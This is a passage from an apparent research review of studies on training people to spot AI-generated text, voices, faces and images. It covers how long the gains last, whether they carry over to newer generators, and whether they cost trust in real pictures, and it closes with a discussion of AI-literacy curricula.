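Feedback also seems to help readers. The short lessons that Clark and colleagues tested included only three practice rounds and helped slightly at best. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts, or at least learn when they can't*, Milička and colleagues (2025) gave 254 Czech speakers a longer series of text pairs, each with one text written by a person and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants randomly assigned to learn the right answer after every pair became more accurate, and their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. Those who had to wait until the end for the answers made the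 most mistakes when they felt most certain.

Some people may learn to spot AI-generated text without lessons. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had people judge 300 non-fiction articles. The majority vote of five frequent users of AI writing tools was wrong about only one article. That is far better than the 55% accuracy of Clark's best-taught readers, but a vote of five cancels many individual mistakes. The study also can't show that using chatbots created the skill, since people who are sensitive to writing style may use the tools differently or notice more when they do.

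The evidence on speech is older and less encouraging. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, tested 529 people with recordings in English and Mandarin. Listeners identified 73% of the fake recordings, and hearing examples of fake speech beforehand helped only slightly. Longer training might help more, since the training that seems to work for text and faces takes hours or hundreds of trials, far more practice than these listeners had.

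Training on faces may not carry over to voices. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) had the same people judge both in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*. Participants did better than chance with each, but the researchers concluded that spotting AI faces and spotting AI voices are not one general ability. A course meant to protect people from phone scams would therefore need to include practice with voices.

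## Do the gains last, carry over to new AI systems and leave trust in real media intact?

Most of the experiments that found gains tested people within minutes of the lesson. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested them again after two weeks. They recruited 1,200 US adults and gave each of them no lesson or one of five short ones:

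- Written tips described five kinds of error, matching the five categories in the Northwestern guide.
- Illustrated tips gave the same descriptions, each with an AI-made picture that showed the error.
- A game gave people 30 seconds to find and click on the error in each of those pictures.
- Feedback alone meant judging ten pictures, half of them real, and learning after each one whether the answer was right.
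- An explanation described in one paragraph how image generators work.

Everyone then judged 15 pictures, ten AI-made and five real. The AI-made ones included output from DALL-E 3 and Midjourney as well as viral fakes. The follow-up used 15 different pictures. Geissler and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 600 new people, this time registering their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand. The table shows the percentage of pictures that people classified correctly.

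| Lesson | First study: AI, same day | AI, two weeks later | Real, same day | Repeat: AI, same day | AI, two weeks later | Real, same day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 63.5 | 84.0 | 68.5 | 68.9 | 83.3 |
| Written tips | 68.8 | 68.1 | 83.0 | 79.8 | 75.8 | 77.7 |
| Illustrated tips | 74.3 | 68.4 | 80.0 | 81.1 | 77.5 | 83.1 |
| Game | 65.7 | 61.5 | 81.4 | 77.7 | 75.1 | 74.8 |
| Feedback alone | 60.0 | 63.6 | 84.3 | 69.2 | 74.9 | 85.0 |
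| Explanation | 64.5 | 64.0 | 84.0 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 80.2 |

### How much remains after weeks or months

In the first study, illustrated tips raised detection of AI-made pictures by 13 points on the day of the lesson, and written tips raised it by 7.5 points. The other three lessons made no significant difference, although one of them, the game, did when the study was repeated.

The gains in the first study had faded two weeks later, but they may not have disappeared. People who had read either kind of tips still scored about five points higher than the untaught group. No group was significantly ahead, and Geissler and colleagues concluded that the effects had not persisted. However, only 764 of the 1,112 people in the main analysis came back. If scores varied as much as they had on the first day, the follow-up had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about nine points and a lower chance of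 detecting a smaller one.

In the repeat, the illustrated-tips group was still 8.6 points ahead after two weeks, and this time the difference was significant. Averaging the two follow-ups, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a remaining gain of about six points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 10), about half the original gain. The follow-up scores are noisy, though. In the repeat, people who received only feedback showed almost no gain that day but were six points ahead of the untaught group two weeks later.

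Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, waited much longer to retest people. They taught 524 people to spot synthetic faces, using a short video and practice questions with explained answers, and retested 342 of them five months later. They divided people by generator, lesson and test format, and made 20 comparisons between scores just after the lesson and scores at the retest. The changes ranged from a fall of 7.3 points to a rise of 6.4, and none was statistically significant.

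This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Each comparison involved only about 34 people, too few to rule out a fall of several points. The main retest also reused the pictures from the test that followed the lesson. People did about as well on new pictures, but those may have been easier or harder than the old ones. Everyone had received a lesson, so the experiment can't show how much better they did after five months than untaught people would have.

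### Whether a lesson works on other generators

Guo and colleagues also compared a general lesson, which covered the typical errors of five generators, with a specific lesson, which covered only the generator whose faces the person would be judging. The table gives accuracy before and after each lesson when people judged one face at a time.

| Generator | General lesson | Specific lesson |
|---|---|---|
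| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

For the two newest generators, the specific lesson was clearly better. The general lesson did not improve accuracy on GPT-5 faces and lowered it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 faces, mainly because people doubted more of the real faces. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend specific lessons. But outside an experiment, people rarely know which generator might have made a picture, so the general lesson is closer to what a public guide can offer.

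Unlike Guo and colleagues, Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025) tested people on a generator that the training had not covered. In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, they gave 237 people lessons that used only StyleGAN3 faces and tested them on faces from both StyleGAN3 and StyleGAN2. Across the whole experiment, people caught 78% of the StyleGAN3 faces and 51% of the StyleGAN2 faces, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the skill had not carried over well.

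Their own figures support a more hopeful reading, because most of the gain seems to have carried over, though only between two closely related generators. The StyleGAN2 faces, which had no obvious errors, were much harder to spot from the start. The reported averages imply that the first lesson raised the hit rate from about 36% to 59% for StyleGAN2 and from about 68% to 84% for StyleGAN3. After allowing for the extra false alarms, d′ rose by about 0.4 in both cases. There was no untaught group, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

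In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, the lesson covered errors from both StyleGAN2 and diffusion models. Trained people caught 63% of the StyleGAN2 faces, compared with 24% for untrained people. Untrained people already caught 93% of the diffusion faces, which left little room to improve, and trained people caught 95%. Each figure is based on only four pictures.

Faces from newer generators aren't always harder to spot. In both experiments, participants who had no training did better with diffusion faces than with StyleGAN faces. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 often make portraits look overly polished. Seeing these easier faces may give people false confidence. In Gilbert's article, Dawel says many people think they can spot AI faces because they have played with ChatGPT or DALL-E, whose faces are less realistic than those from the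 most advanced face generators.

Dunn and colleagues removed faces with obvious flaws, then tested 125 people, including 36 super-recognizers. People of average face-recognition ability did only slightly better than chance, yet they were confident in their answers. Gilbert attributes this to visual rules that people learned from earlier systems. The experiment included no training, so the conclusion that this skill is hard to teach is inferred from how poorly even super-recognizers did.

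The successful lessons have been tested on only some of the generators in use. Dawel's team, Gray's team and the Southampton researchers used StyleGAN faces. Kamali and colleagues used pictures from diffusion models such as Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The newest generator in these experiments is the one OpenAI offered through GPT-5 in August 2025, and none of the experiments used GPT Image2 or Nano Banana2.

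Lessons about particular errors may also go out of date quickly. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* reports that tips about abnormal details, incoherent text and blurry backgrounds helped people judge AI-made images shown with headlines. But half of the AI-made images in the study had at least one of these features, and the tips may not help with images that have none.

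Geissler and colleagues reply that forgers often use cheaper, lower-quality tools and don't need perfect realism to fool someone scrolling quickly. That is a good reason to keep teaching people about visible errors for now, but it will become weaker as the cheap tools improve.

### What happens to trust in real pictures

Geissler and colleagues say that their lessons improved detection "while maintaining trust in real images", but their first study doesn't establish that trust was maintained. Accuracy on real pictures was 84.0% without a lesson and 80.0% with illustrated tips. The researchers ran equivalence tests to check whether each lesson changed this accuracy by less than five points in either direction, and the results were inconclusive for every lesson. For illustrated tips, the confidence interval ran from a gain of about one point to a loss of about nine.

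In the repeat study, accuracy on real pictures was almost the same with illustrated tips (83.1%) as without them (83.3%), which is more reassuring than the first study's result. Combining the two studies gives an estimated loss in accuracy of about 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a one-point gain to a six-point loss. Illustrated tips did more than make people suspicious, since d′, a measure of how well people tell real pictures from AI-generated ones, rose by about 0.2 in the first study and 0.4 in the repeat when calculated from group averages.

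In the repeat, people who played the game, by contrast, caught nine percentage points more of the AI-made pictures but did 8.5 points worse on real ones, a significant loss. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell the two apart, was about 1.43, compared with 1.45 for people who had no lesson, so the game had simply made them more likely to answer "fake".

Lessons on spotting synthetic faces have more clearly reduced people's accuracy on real ones. In a study by Chen and colleagues, participants' accuracy after one lesson rose from 52.0% to 71.3% on synthetic faces but fell from 64.0% to 59.2% on real ones. After a second lesson, accuracy was slightly lower, at 70.0% on synthetic faces and 56.8% on real ones. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, the 95 trained people recognized 79.1% of synthetic faces and 63.2% of real ones, while the 89 untrained people recognized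 58.3% and 78.4%. The trained group was slightly more accurate overall, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

Part of the problem may be that many lessons show people only fakes. Some of Chen and colleagues' participants saw only synthetic faces with their errors pointed out, while others also saw real faces. Between the first lesson and the second, accuracy on real faces fell from 59.1% to 54% in the group that saw only fakes, and by about one point in each of the other groups. This comparison is only suggestive. Geissler's game also fits this explanation, because every picture in it contained an error to find. But the intelligence analysts' lesson included flawed real photographs, and their accuracy on real pictures rose.

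Even a small loss of accuracy on real images matters when most images are real. Suppose someone looks through 1,000 images, of which 50 are AI-made, and performs as people did in Geissler's first study. Without a lesson, they would catch about 31 fakes and wrongly flag about 152 real images. With illustrated tips, they would catch about 37 fakes and wrongly flag about 190 real images. Either way, only about one in six flagged images would be fake.

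The difference behind the six extra fakes caught was statistically significant, but the difference behind the 38 extra false alarms was not. At the rates found in the repeat, the lesson would again help people catch about six more fakes but would add only about two false alarms. People may also doubt fewer pictures in ordinary life than in an experiment where they have to judge every image and two-thirds are fake.

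### The case for AI-literacy curricula

Supporters of AI-literacy curricula can accept these results, because they want schools to teach much more than how to spot visual flaws such as malformed hands. *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?* reports that UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, has called media and information literacy a core countermeasure to the risks of generative AI. On this view, this teaching helps people evaluate information critically and resist manipulation.

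Cedric Keyrouz (2026) makes a more concrete proposal in a policy brief for the Media and Journalism Research Center and the Maharat Foundation. Keyrouz recommends using real examples to teach verification and responsible sharing, and explaining how recommendations and likes affect what people see. For the brief, Keyrouz surveyed 36 Lebanese students and interviewed four. All 36 said that in the previous three months they had come across content they suspected was AI-generated, manipulated or false. Most (64%) said they usually ignored suspicious content, and 17% said they reported it. Some could describe ways to check a post, but the interviews also showed uncertainty about what to trust and whether reporting achieved anything. The survey is too small to represent Lebanese students in general, and it did not test whether the recommended teaching works.

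The best argument for this approach is that checking a source doesn't depend on finding a flaw in the picture. A student who asks who first posted a picture, and whether any reliable outlet has confirmed the event, can catch a flawless fake. The same questions can expose a false caption on a real photograph, or confirm that a surprising picture is real. Tests of artifact tips can't measure this skill, because they show pictures without a source. Geissler and colleagues even asked participants whether they had looked up any of the images online, as an honesty check. A course could return to the same skills over several years, which might reduce the fading seen after a single lesson.

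The benefits of general advice can fade too. Kamali and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Guess and colleagues in which Facebook's tips for spotting false news improved Americans' ability to tell it from mainstream news by 26.5%. The gain faded over time, and the tips did not help in a population with low social media use. Kamali and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online to check misinformation sometimes made people more likely to believe it. Both studies concern news stories, so they are only indirect evidence about AI-made pictures.

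Another objection is that media literacy puts too much of the work on individuals. In an article from UC Davis, Cindy Shen, a communication researcher who teaches media literacy, compares AI-made misinformation to pollution. Shen argues that people once saved mental effort by believing what they saw, and that making skepticism the default forces everyone to question every picture. Shen considers media literacy important but insufficient, and wants platforms and governments to take more responsibility. Keyrouz agrees that students should not carry the whole burden, so the two differ mainly in emphasis.

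Shen's argument is strongest against lessons that increase false alarms. Checking sources can expose a fake or restore trust in a real picture, but it takes time and people have to repeat it for every doubtful image. Some of Shen's research suggests that it is worth teaching people to judge an image's content. In a study of over 28,000 AI-made Instagram pictures, Shen and colleagues found unreal physical features, behavior or settings even in the most lifelike ones, so viewers could often doubt such images because of what they show.

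There is little evidence on whether lessons change what people share. In Geissler's first study, people who had seen the illustrated tips were willing to share 6.3% of the fakes they had recognized, compared with 14.7% for people who had no lesson. The difference was no longer statistically significant after two weeks, and the repeat study found no significant effect even on the first day.

No published trial of a full AI-literacy course appears to have measured whether students became better at spotting AI-made media. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) evaluated one-off workshops at three government high schools in New South Wales, surveying 205 students beforehand and 163 afterwards. It measured self-reported knowledge and confidence, and students' responses to statements about topics such as bias and privacy. Participants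 in Dunn and colleagues' study were overconfident, which suggests that confidence is a poor substitute for a detection test. A fair trial would give real and AI-made posts, with their captions and sources, to students who had and had not taken the course, let them search the web, and count both the fakes they caught and the real posts they rejected.
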